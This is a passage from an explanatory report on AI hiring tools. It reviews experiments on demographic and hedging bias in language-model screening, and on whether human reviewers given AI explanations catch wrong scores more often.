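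Hobbies and activities may carry some information about a candidate's skills, as a robotics club might for an engineering job. But Tan and colleagues also compared résumés that differed only in the stated language, for jobs that required no particular language, and the Chinese-associated version won most often with all four models they tried. Their résumés used deliberately strong cultural stereotypes, so the results show that models can respond to such details, but not how often discrimination occurs in real hiring.

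### Asking for reasons changes the scores

Tan and colleagues ran every test with and without asking the model to explain its result in two or three sentences before giving it. In one setting, the model compared an altered résumé with the original, and in the other it scored each résumé from 1 to 100. The table shows the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, and how far results were, on average, from what would be expected if the added details had no effect. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

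| Setting and measure | Without reasons | With reasons | Models better with reasons | Models worse with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, gap between groups | 0.065 | 0.072 | 9 | 9 |
| Comparison, distance from no effect | 0.201 | 0.222 | 6 | 12 |
| Scoring, gap between groups | 0.063 | 0.072 | 8 | 10 |
| Scoring, distance from no effect | 0.702 | 0.759 | 9 | 9 |

All four averages got worse with reasons, and Tan and colleagues write that asking for explanations may amplify bias. But the gap between groups grew on average by less than one percentage point in each setting. It grew in about half of the models and shrank in about half, and none of the four splits was statistically significant. The figures for distance from no effect are larger, but they also include changes that affect all groups equally, such as a higher score for any résumé that lists hobbies. This evidence doesn't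 show that asking for reasons generally increases bias, but employers can't count on reasons to reduce it. If reviewers see reasons with the scores, a bias audit of a version that returned only scores may not apply.

### Hedged and confident answers

A reason can easily leave out race and gender, but a reason about an interview answer might mention how the candidate spoke. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* with 100 interview questions, each with a confident answer and a hedged one, which used phrases such as "I think" or "sort of" that make a statement less definite. Seven models, most of them small, scored simulated ten-question interviews on a scale of 1 to 5 and explained each score.

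Hedged answers scored 2.61 on average and confident ones 3.28. Every model scored the confident answers higher, with the largest gap, 1.30 points, from Llama 3.3 70B. Kharchenko and colleagues treat hedging as a marker of gender because women hedge more often, but in the study of job interviews they cite, women hedged only slightly more than men (22.1 hedges per 1,000 words versus 20.3). A penalty for hedging would hurt hesitant speakers of both sexes much more than it would hurt women as a group.

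The stated reasons seldom identified hedging as the problem. Six models' explanations of final decisions cited a lack of detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews, but also in 53 of 66 confident ones. Because this criticism was so common in both groups, a reviewer could hardly use it to recognise a penalty for hedging. Explicit criticism of communication skills was rare, appearing in two of Llama 3.3 70B's 11 hedged interviews and none of its confident ones. The difference was clearer in the praise. The same model's explanations praised the clarity of eight confident interviews and no hedged ones, but missing praise is hard to notice when reading a single explanation.

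Style sometimes appeared in a reason. One candidate said that in a team conflict they tried to understand different perspectives and mediate. Gemma 2 2B gave this answer a 2 and cited a lack of assertiveness. A reviewer could reject that reason under a conflict resolution rubric like Paula Brandt's, which calls for hearing the other side and reaching an agreement. But if the reason for a low score is that the answer "could be more specific", the reviewer has little to check, since that is true of almost any answer.

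The complaint about detail may sometimes have been fair. In one pair, the hedged candidate tried to prioritise tasks by urgency and impact while keeping track of deadlines, but the confident one also mentioned using task management tools. Some of the difference in scores may therefore reflect content, which makes the average penalty for hedging uncertain. For the same reason, a reviewer would struggle to separate style from content even when reading the full answer.

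Kharchenko and colleagues also tried to reduce the penalty. Telling the models to ignore hedging narrowed the average gap from 0.67 to 0.60. Adding worked examples and a request for fuller reasoning narrowed it to 0.52, but for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B the gap was wider than at the start. As in the Singapore study, the effect of asking for more explanation depended on the model.

### One candidate's reason and a group's interview rate

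Reviewers cannot tell from a reason, even one that is true and relevant to the job, whether a candidate would have passed with a different name. Suppose two groups of 100 equally qualified people apply, and the software recommends 30 people from group A and 40 from group B for interview. If bias explains the whole gap and only ever harms group A, ten of the 70 people rejected from group A lost an interview because of bias, and the other 60 would have been rejected anyway.

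Each of the 70 pages can give a plausible reason, such as limited experience of scheduling. A reviewer who knew about the gap still couldn't tell from these reasons which ten people to reinstate. Reinstating all 70 would correct ten biased decisions but make 60 harmful overrides.

The gap is visible only across many candidates. With 20 people in each group, the expected numbers of interviews are six and eight, and chance can easily reverse them. The number needed in each group is roughly:

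n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The terms in the second bracket measure how much each group's rate varies by chance, and 0.1 is the gap. An employer therefore needs about 350 candidates in each group. To detect a gap between 30 and 32 per cent, similar in size to the one Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it would need about 8,400 in each group.

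Testing the same applications under two names is much more efficient, because the candidates' qualifications cannot differ. Only pairs that receive different decisions provide information about the gap. If decisions favour group B in 11 per cent of pairs and group A in 1 per cent, the gap is again 10 points, but about 90 pairs are enough to detect it with the same reliability. An employer can run this test before any real candidate applies.

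Data from real applicants are harder to interpret, because the groups may differ in experience or education. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built about 61,000 résumés from US population statistics to keep these differences realistic. They estimated how much of a score gap came through qualifications, how much through names and addresses, and how much remained as a direct effect of gender or race. Suppose men's longer work histories earn them 2 extra points on average, but the software scores men 2 points below women with the same history. The average scores would be equal, even though the software scores men lower than equally qualified women.

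Yu and colleagues found opposing effects that largely cancelled out in 6 of 120 combinations of model, job, résumé format and protected characteristic. They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé neither stated the characteristic nor included a photo, which they attribute to models inferring gender or race from other details. Their results depend on a statistical model and on which details count as legitimate qualifications, but they show why equal average scores do not rule out bias.

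Rejected candidates rarely have access to these figures. A group lawsuit can help by combining many cases. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. These claims depend on how the software treats groups, whereas the Eightfold suit concerns secrecy.

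### When people shift the criteria

People can also give acceptable reasons for biased hiring decisions. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked participants to judge male and female applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated. Participants changed their view of what the job required to suit whichever qualifications the man had, rather than rating the men as better qualified than the women.

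Phelan, Moss-Racusin and Rudman found a similar shift in *Competent Yet Out in the Cold* (2008), an experiment on hiring managers. Competence influenced the decision more than social skills did for most applicants, but social skills counted for more when the applicant was an assertive woman. Evaluators considered these women competent but less socially skilled. They could reject such a woman for her social skills and sincerely regard that as a relevant reason, without noticing that the same weakness would have mattered less in a man.

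The reasoning about Williams and Baker has the same form. Military experience counted as transferable in one case and as a serious weakness in the other, and either judgment could be defended on its own. Replacing AI reasons with human ones would therefore not by itself solve the problem, although the similarity does not show that the model and the participants reached their decisions in the same way. An employer can at least repeat the decision with software using another name, which is impossible with a recruiter who remembers the first application.

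Uhlmann and Cohen found that the discrimination disappeared when participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender. This supports writing a rubric before interviews begin. Karvonen and Marks asked for a single decision on each candidate and gave the models no detailed job description, which left plenty of room for the criteria to shift. A detailed rubric for each criterion might leave less room, but its wording has to be specific. Kharchenko and colleagues gave their models a five-level scale with general phrases such as "some good examples", and hedged answers still scored lower.

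### What a reviewer can still catch

Reasons are more useful when they state a bad criterion outright. Suppose the reason on a candidate's page is "an 18-month career gap suggests weak commitment". The dates may be correct, but the reviewer can reject the reason without any group statistics, because the employer never required continuous employment and the gap could reflect illness or caring for a child.

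The employer can also use that sentence to look for a wider problem, by searching every page for mentions of career gaps and rescoring those applications with the gap removed from the work history. If the scores rise, the gap was lowering them, and if they don't, the stated reason was probably a rationalisation.

More women than men may have career gaps, so finding that the reasons mention gaps more often for women would not prove that the software treats women's gaps more harshly. To test that, the employer would have to submit the same work history under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores. The test should include applications whose reasons never mention a gap, since the software may penalise some of those candidates too.

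## Whether reviewers in hiring experiments correct more wrong scores

Paula Brandt's planning score stays wrong unless a reviewer reads the sentence beside it, compares it with the rubric and changes the 2 to a 4. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving them applications with known right answers and AI advice that is sometimes wrong, then counting how often they reject the wrong advice. In the most direct test of this kind in hiring, people who saw explanations caught about as many errors as people who didn't.

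### Sixteen résumés and four wrong verdicts

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments with 1,403 people. Participants played recruiters looking for a head of quality management at a car company. After two practice résumés with feedback, each person used a list of selection criteria to mark the applicants in 16 two-page résumés as suitable or unsuitable. The researchers wrote the résumés so that exactly half the applicants met the criteria, which gave each decision a right answer.

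A control group reviewed the résumés without advice. The other groups also saw a verdict from an earlier screening, which was right for 12 résumés and wrong for four. The researchers chose at random which résumés got a wrong verdict, so those résumés were no harder than the rest on average, and the advice is probably the cause of any lower accuracy on them.

The screening was fictional. In the first two experiments, some participants read that Julia Schmid, a recruiter new to the company, had done it, and others read that it came from software called AI-Hire. The source made little difference to how well people did. The 242 human-resources employees, who had about three years' experience on average, did no better than the 370 students. The table shows the percentage of right decisions in all five experiments. The last two columns combine everyone who received advice, whatever its source and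 whether or not it came with an explanation.

| Participants and type of advice | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students, human or AI advice | 68.2 | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| 242 HR employees, human or AI advice | 68.2 | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| 328 students, AI advice with or without coloured words | 70.6 | 78.4 | 61.1 |
| 143 students, the same with no time limit | 72.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
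| 320 students, AI advice with or without bars | 72.0 | 76.9 | 63.0 |

In the last experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by about 5 points and incorrect advice lowered it by about 9. Correct advice was three times as common, so overall accuracy barely changed.

Out of every 100 verdicts in the last experiment, 75 were right, and reviewers kept 57.7 of these and wrongly overrode the other 17.3. They corrected 15.7 of the 25 wrong verdicts and accepted the other 9.3. That makes 73.4 right decisions, whereas accepting every verdict would have produced 75. The totals for the other four experiments range from 67.5 to 74.1, so in all five the reviewers were slightly less accurate than the AI.

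Overreliance was therefore only part of the problem. Reviewers who get 72 per cent right on their own will disagree with many of the correct verdicts from a system that gets 75 per cent right. They can improve on the system only if they know when they are right to disagree with it, and these participants often didn't. In the first experiment, people who followed incorrect advice rated its quality about as highly as people who followed correct advice.

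### Coloured words and bars

The other three experiments tested whether explanations would help. The researchers told all participants who received advice that it came from AI-Hire, and showed some an explanation as well. In two of these experiments, the explanation coloured words in the résumé, with darker shades for words that supposedly had more influence on the advice. Participants at first had 60 seconds for each résumé. Some found the colours overwhelming and many felt rushed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with no time limit.

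The last experiment used a format closer to per-criterion reasoning. Each selection criterion had a bar from 0 to 100 per cent, which was green if the applicant fully met the criterion and red otherwise. Participants knew that anything below 100 per cent made an applicant unsuitable.

People who saw the bars judged 74.3 per cent of résumés correctly, compared with 72.6 per cent for those who saw only the verdict. The difference was not statistically significant, and the coloured words made even less difference. In the 60-second experiment, people with coloured words did significantly better than people with no advice (74.4 per cent against 70.6). That comparison doesn't show that explanations help, because people who got the same advice without an explanation scored 73.7 per cent.

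Overall accuracy may not show a change in how many errors reviewers catch, so the next table separates wrong advice from right advice. It shows the approximate percentage-point change when the advice came with an explanation, converted from the regression results of Cecil and colleagues.

| Explanation | Accuracy with wrong advice | Accuracy with right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured words, 60 seconds per résumé | +5 | −1 |
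| Coloured words, no time limit | −7 | +3 |
| Bars | +2 | +2 |

None of the three changes in the share of wrong verdicts that participants corrected was statistically significant, and they weren't all in the same direction. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, so each estimate is imprecise. Averaging the three, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a gain of about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from a loss of 3 to a gain of 6. A large benefit therefore seems unlikely, but a small one is possible. If 25 of 100 verdicts are wrong, a gain of 6 points, the top of that range, means one or two more corrections.

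Cecil and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the result. A verdict may work as an anchor, drawing attention to whatever in the résumé agrees with it. The explanation also gives people more to process, and people under strain tend to take in information superficially. Removing the time limit should have reduced that strain, but it didn't make participants significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. It only made those who saw coloured words more likely to follow correct advice.

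### What the bars showed beside a wrong verdict

The bars were supposed to help reviewers notice when an explanation contradicted the AI's verdict. In the example that Cecil and colleagues give, every bar is green but the verdict is "unsuitable". Brandt's planning score has the same fault. However, the interpretation of the result depends on which bars accompanied each wrong verdict, and the article does not describe them.

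If the bars were always true, a participant could have got all 16 right by ignoring the verdict and the résumé, marking applicants with only green bars as suitable and rejecting everyone else. Participants who saw the bars got 74.3 per cent right. This would mean that they hardly used a perfect aid, which would be discouraging for anyone who hopes that reviewers will notice when a score contradicts its reasons.

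Now suppose that the researchers made the bars fit the wrong verdicts. An applicant would then have a green bar for a qualification they lacked, or a red bar for one they had. Such a bar would be false in the same way as the claim that Brandt didn't tell her supervisors, and reviewers could discover the error only by checking the résumé. A false red bar at least shows the reviewer which criterion to check, but if every bar is green, the reviewer has to check every criterion. The experiment would then show that false explanations did not make people noticeably more likely to accept wrong advice, but it would not show whether people notice contradictions.

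Two results are somewhat more consistent with the bars being false. People with bars were accurate close to 75 per cent of the time, which is what they would have achieved by trusting every verdict. They also rated wrong advice as highly as people without bars did, although a visible contradiction should have lowered their opinion of it. Neither result is decisive, because people who barely looked at the bars would have produced the same results.

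### Confidence after wrong advice

After each decision, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Without bars, their average confidence was about 5.4 when the advice was right and 5.0 when it was wrong, compared with 5.2 for people who had no advice. Wrong advice evidently made them hesitate, even though they often accepted it. With bars, confidence was about 5.4 after right advice and 5.3 after wrong advice, so the hesitation almost disappeared.

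That hesitation could be useful in a real office, because a recruiter who can't reread every transcript is likely to return to the decisions that felt doubtful. If explanations remove the doubt but not the errors, the recruiter will recheck fewer of the wrong scores.

Cecil and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, that the bars made some wrong verdicts easier to spot and people felt surer about rejecting them. The averages can't show whether this is right, because they combine people who rejected the wrong advice with people who accepted it. But if the bars had helped many people spot errors, accuracy with wrong advice should have risen by more than the 2 points in the table. The effect on confidence is also small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and neither experiment with coloured words found a significant one.

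### Students, strict criteria and frequent errors

Only students took part in the experiments with explanations, although between a quarter and a half of them had some experience in human resources. The researchers considered students adequate stand-ins because employees in the second experiment had made much the same decisions as students, but that comparison involved advice without explanations. Experienced recruiters might find a bar chart more useful because they know which criteria applicants tend to exaggerate, or they might skip it because they are so used to such charts.

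The task was also stricter than most hiring, because an applicant either met every criterion or was unsuitable. Judging that is more like checking for a licence than rating how someone handled a quarrel. A reviewer scoring on a scale from 1 to 5 has more room to disagree with the AI and to be wrong. Participants also knew that a bad decision would harm nobody, so they may have taken less care than a recruiter who will have to work with the person hired.

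The advice was wrong a quarter of the time, and a real system may be wrong more or less often. If right and wrong advice always had the effects seen in the last experiment, advice would raise overall accuracy whenever it was right more than about 65 per cent of the time. For the human-resources employees, who lost more from wrong advice and gained less from right advice, the figure is about 79 per cent. However, reviewers probably wouldn't behave the same way at every error rate. They have less reason to keep looking for mistakes if they find one on every fiftieth page instead of every fourth, and they may stop.

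### Understanding a screen and finding an error

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested explanations on 410 human-resources managers in Germany. They recreated part of a vendor's dashboard that ranked candidates and showed how well each one's skills matched the job. The vendor's advertising image gave the top candidate an A without explanation, although the candidates below had much better skill matches.

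Every manager first saw a plain version of the ranking and then one of three versions with short notes. One version listed the factors that mattered for each candidate, such as expected salary or work experience. Another gave "what if" statements, for example that a candidate would rank first with five more years of experience. The third listed the ranking criteria, including an expected salary below €50,000.

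Managers rated each version for qualities such as trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness. They also judged five statements about it, such as "The data foundation is known", by answering yes, no or can't tell. All three kinds of note raised the ratings, but the increase was statistically significant only among managers who considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, first for the plain version and then for the version with notes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

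| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Important factors | "What if" statements | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.73 → 2.17* |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20* |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35* | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Someone guessing at random would get 1.67 right, so most of these scores are not far above chance. The contrast between ratings and understanding was sharpest for the version with the ranking criteria. Managers rated it more highly than the plain version, yet all three groups understood it less well. Kalff and Simbeck think the detail overwhelmed people. Another possibility is that extra text makes people feel they can answer a question when the right answer is still "can't tell".

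The only large improvement, from 1.98 to 3.35, came from managers with high self-rated knowledge who saw the important factors. Their starting score was the lowest of any group. The other two high-knowledge groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain screen, and because managers were randomly assigned to the three versions, all three groups should have started at about the same level. If this group had started at the average of the other two, it would have gained about 1.0 instead of 1.4. That is still large, and its final score is the best in the table, so the low start probably exaggerates the benefit but doesn't account for all of it. No group saw the plain version twice, so the experiment can't rule out that practice or fatigue also affected the second set of answers.

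The statements tested what people could conclude from the screen, and there were no résumés to compare it with, so even a manager with five correct answers had not found an error in the ranking. Reviewers can understand an explanation without finding errors, or find errors without understanding it. One reviewer might understand that planning counts for a third of Brandt's total and that she got a 2, but not check what she said, while another might misread the chart but notice in the transcript that she set a start date and a later check.

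Understanding a screen helps a reviewer object to its criteria. A manager who sees that a low expected salary moved someone up the list can ask whether salary should count. But the note "expected salary" doesn't show whether salary raised or lowered the candidate's place, or by how much. Kalff and Simbeck left such details out of the version that worked best.

### Reasons in full sentences

Neither of these experiments used sentences from a language model. Coloured words show which parts of a résumé supposedly affected the score, and bars show a result for each criterion without evidence for it. The managers in Germany saw short notes that the researchers wrote. None of these formats includes a specific claim about what a candidate did, such as that Brandt "did not tell the supervisors about the agreement".

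A specific written claim is easier to check than a bar. If the bar for communication stops at 60 per cent, a reviewer has to go through the whole answer to find out why. With the written claim, the reviewer can search the transcript for "supervisors" and find the email within seconds. But the claim may also be more persuasive than the bar, because it reads like the judgment of someone who has studied the answer. We can't tell from results for bars which effect would be stronger.

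The result of an experiment with written reasons would depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted. The reasons would look very useful if those given for wrong scores always had a visible fault, and useless or harmful if they were always true and plausible. A realistic test needs the mix of errors that real hiring software produces, and the audits described earlier don't establish what that mix is.

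Reviewers would also need to do more than Cecil and colleagues' participants, who had only two possible verdicts and so chose the right one whenever they rejected the wrong one. A reviewer who rejects Brandt's 2 for planning still has to choose among four other scores. Written reasons might help with that choice because they list the steps that earn credit under the rubric. A test should therefore record the new score as well as whether the reviewer changed the original.

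Such a test would have to be large to find a modest benefit. Suppose reviewers correct 63 per cent of wrong scores when shown no reasons for the scores and 68 per cent when shown reasons. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,400 wrong scores in each group. If each reviewer saw four, each group would need about 350 reviewers, and probably more, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. The last experiment by Cecil and colleagues had about 100 people in each group that received advice.

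### When the advice favours one group

Reviewers have even less evidence of an error when the AI favours one of several equally qualified candidates. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this with 528 people in the United States who screened résumés online for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

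In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men for an interview. Four were qualified. Two of these were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as suggested by their names and memberships of student or heritage groups. The fifth man was unqualified, with a résumé written for a different job. A separate panel had rated the work histories, and the researchers used the four most similar ones for each job. Participants who avoided the unqualified man therefore had to choose either two white candidates and one other, or one white candidate and two others.

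Participants made their first selection without AI. In later rounds they saw AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers took the moderate level of bias from tests of real language models. They also reversed the direction of the bias, so some participants saw recommendations that favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs and others saw recommendations that disfavoured them. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates for those jobs.

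| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted complete bias only about one time in ten. The pattern was similar for poorly paid jobs, though participants resisted complete bias slightly more. These percentages describe the make-up of the shortlists, not the share of individual recommendations that people accepted.

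Cecil and colleagues' participants rejected wrong verdicts much more often, in about 60 per cent of cases, probably because the résumés they saw contained evidence against a wrong verdict. Wilson and colleagues deliberately removed such evidence by making the candidates equally good. A reviewer who has to leave out one of four suitable candidates may as well let the AI break the tie, and nothing in that round would show the choice to be a mistake. The harm appears only when many reviewers break ties in the same direction.

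People usually avoided the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, so they weren't simply clicking through. The researchers dropped the 15 per cent of original rounds in which people did choose him. They also dropped other rounds because of an error in how often the software had recommended each group, which left 1,526 of the 2,300 rounds.

Wilson and colleagues also looked for factors that made people less likely to reproduce the AI's bias. Neither hiring experience nor knowing about the use of AI in recruitment made a significant difference. People who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to a large extent. When the AI completely favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, they were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates than without AI. These comparisons were exploratory.

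The most promising result involved an implicit association test, which estimates people's automatic associations, here between race and social status, from how quickly they sort words and pictures. Participants who took the test before screening résumés were about 13 per cent more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs than those who took it afterwards. But no individual comparison was statistically significant, and preference for Asian candidates for poorly paid jobs fell by a similar amount. Taking the test first changed how preferences varied with the status of the job, but that does not mean it made people less likely to follow biased advice.

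Wilson and colleagues did not test whether reasons would have helped. A reason such as "five years of relevant experience" would probably have changed little, because it would have been equally true of the candidates the AI passed over. To notice the preference, a participant would have had to read the reasons for all four qualified men and ask why the same experience counted for only two of them.

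A larger European experiment suggests that professionals have similar difficulty. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined how 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany oversaw AI advice on hiring and lending. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that published the study, the professionals were just as likely to follow the AI's advice whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair. The unit concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

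The professionals could have rejected some recommendations and still accepted the two systems' recommendations at equal rates. If they had followed 80 of every 100 recommendations from each system, they would have blocked 20 from the unfair system and 20 from the fair one, so their review would not have singled out the unfair system. The equal rates are awkward for the EU's AI Act, which relies on human overseers as one of its main safeguards against harm from hiring software.

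## Which forms of explanation make errors easier to catch

A reviewer who reads why the AI gave a score still has to check whether the score is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a single decision only if it makes this check easier than working out the answer from scratch. Fok and Weld think it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the system reached its answer.

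Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports that there is a way through, a person can check the claim only by solving the maze. But if the AI also draws the path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A path that crosses no walls confirms that there is a way through, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

The same type of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. Readers can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but they can't tell whether a reviewer liked a film from highlighted praise alone, because the last line of the review may call the film terrible.

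Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from published studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In all five tests where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did better than either alone when they had the AI's advice and confidence scores without an explanation. This pattern may partly reflect how the tests were sorted, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, they decided that interactive explanations for questions about long texts allowed verification but written explanations for a similar task did not.

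### Three kinds of reason for Paula Brandt

Suppose the reason given for Brandt's score of 2 for planning were "shows limited ability to plan ahead". To check that general judgement, a reviewer would have to read her whole answer and score it against the rubric, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

Suppose the system had given her a 4 and quoted what she said about splitting the calls, starting on Monday and checking the log two weeks later. Those are exactly the steps listed in the rubric. A reviewer could confirm the 4 by finding the quotations in the transcript and reading the sentences around them. Quotations are less useful for low scores. If the system gave her a 2 for conflict resolution and quoted "I was annoyed", the reviewer could confirm that she said it but still not know whether she deserved a 2.

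Like the path through the maze, the claim that Brandt did not tell her supervisors can be checked in only one direction. A reviewer can disprove it by finding her sentence about the email, but searching for "supervisors" and finding nothing would not confirm it, because she might have said "I let both bosses know" instead. Specific claims about what is missing therefore help reviewers find scores that are too low.

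Rankings are harder to verify than scores. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest one. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to that exit would help little, because it doesn't show that the other two are further away. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would show which is nearest. To check a ranking of candidates, a reviewer would need the same evidence for each of them.

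A reviewer who finds an error also has to work out the correct score. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time and two people who can always tell when it is right. Alone, one gets 80 per cent of cases right and the other 50 per cent. With the AI, they reach 82 and 55 per cent, because they still have to solve the cases it gets wrong themselves. A reviewer who knows that Brandt's score of 2 is wrong needs the rubric for every level, not just level 2, to see that the score should be 4.

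### When separate assessments agree

Showing reviewers several assessments instead of one could give them more to check. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of doing so outside hiring, with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw 16 real listings with photographs, technical details and an asking price, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the right answers.

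GPT-5.1 assessed each listing three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. Every participant saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the separate assessments, some written explanations, and some both. The combined verdict was right for 75 per cent of listings whether or not the separate assessments agreed, so their agreement did not indicate whether the verdict was correct. The table shows how participants responded, in per cent.

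| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| No written explanations | 69.9 | 40.0 |
| Written explanations | 74.6 | 37.7 |
| Separate assessments agreed but were hidden | 70.8 | 37.5 |
| Separate assessments agreed and were visible | 80.0 | 25.0 |
| Separate assessments disagreed but were hidden | 68.8 | 46.2 |
| Separate assessments disagreed and were visible | 69.4 | 46.7 |

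Written explanations made people more likely to accept right advice, but there is no sign that they made people better at spotting errors. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a drop well within what chance could produce. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points because people accepted more advice from a system that was usually right.

Showing people that the assessments agreed had a stronger effect. Out of 100 verdicts, 75 were right and 25 were wrong. People who saw the agreement kept 60 of the right verdicts and corrected about 6 of the wrong ones. When the assessments were hidden, people kept about 53 and corrected 9. Showing agreement therefore raised total accuracy by almost 4 points but reduced the number of corrections by a third. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate system, showing agreement would lower total accuracy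 when the system was right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

Showing the assessments made almost no difference when they disagreed. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to interpret the disagreement, since each explanation justified its own assessment and none discussed why the assessments differed. They didn't record whether participants looked at the separate assessments, so some may not have seen the disagreement.

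Agreement between assessments is less reassuring if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two assessments are each right 75 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are right in 56.25 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 6.25 per cent, so when they agree, they are right 90 per cent of the time (56.25 / 62.5). If one repeats the other, they are still right only 75 per cent of the time when they agree. The car assessments all came from one model, so they could easily share errors.

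Criterion scores may have the same problem if the software has a halo effect, as essay-scoring models did. The used-car results suggest that reviewers might accept a page with scores of 4, 4 and 4 more readily and correct fewer of its errors.

The result for cars may not apply to candidates, however. The photographs and the technical details were both evidence of whether the price was reasonable, so people had some reason to treat agreement as confirmation. Brandt's planning and communication scores measure different skills. Recruiters expect candidates to be better at some things than others, and might find three identical scores suspicious. They also choose among five levels instead of two, and may know more about judging people than these participants knew about pricing cars.

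### Written explanations of chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) directly compared written and visual explanations in medicine. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays. All had training in reading them, but none was a specialist radiologist. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 per cent of the time.

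Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a written one, 20 with a heat map marking the areas that supposedly influenced the AI, and 20 with both. When the AI was wrong, people with only the written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with the heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. When images with right and wrong advice were counted together, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four formats.

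Three radiologists also rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Wrong advice was especially persuasive when the written explanation was relatively accurate, making people 10.1 per cent more likely to agree than with no explanation. The equivalent in hiring would be a wrong score shown with true facts about the candidate. Checking those facts against the transcript would only reassure the reviewer.

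Participants liked the written explanations best and believed that the AI with heat maps alone was less accurate, although all four versions were equally accurate. An employer that chooses a format based on recruiters' preferences could therefore choose the one that leads reviewers to miss the most errors.

Combining the formats worked better when correct advice came with an accurate explanation and wrong advice with an inaccurate one. In those cases, people with both formats were 7.1 points more accurate than people with text alone. A hiring system could place a written reason next to the highlighted passage it refers to. But the benefit may not carry over to hiring, since coloured words in résumés did not help participants in the experiments by Cecil and colleagues.

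Later studies support the warning about written explanations, with some qualifications. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations by language models led people to follow the AI more often, but overall accuracy barely changed. Much of the increase in following the AI came from cases where it was wrong, though this finding is exploratory because the researchers did not design the experiment to test it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people believed long, plausible explanations without closely checking their facts or logic.

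But *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text. Wrong explanations in both formats could also reinforce each other. When the visual and written explanations conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI. In the used-car experiment, however, visible disagreement had no effect, so an employer can't assume that reviewers will treat a contradiction as a warning.

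### What hundreds of experiments show on average

Two large reviews put these results in context. Both use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, within the groups. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average was better by half a standard deviation.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either result.

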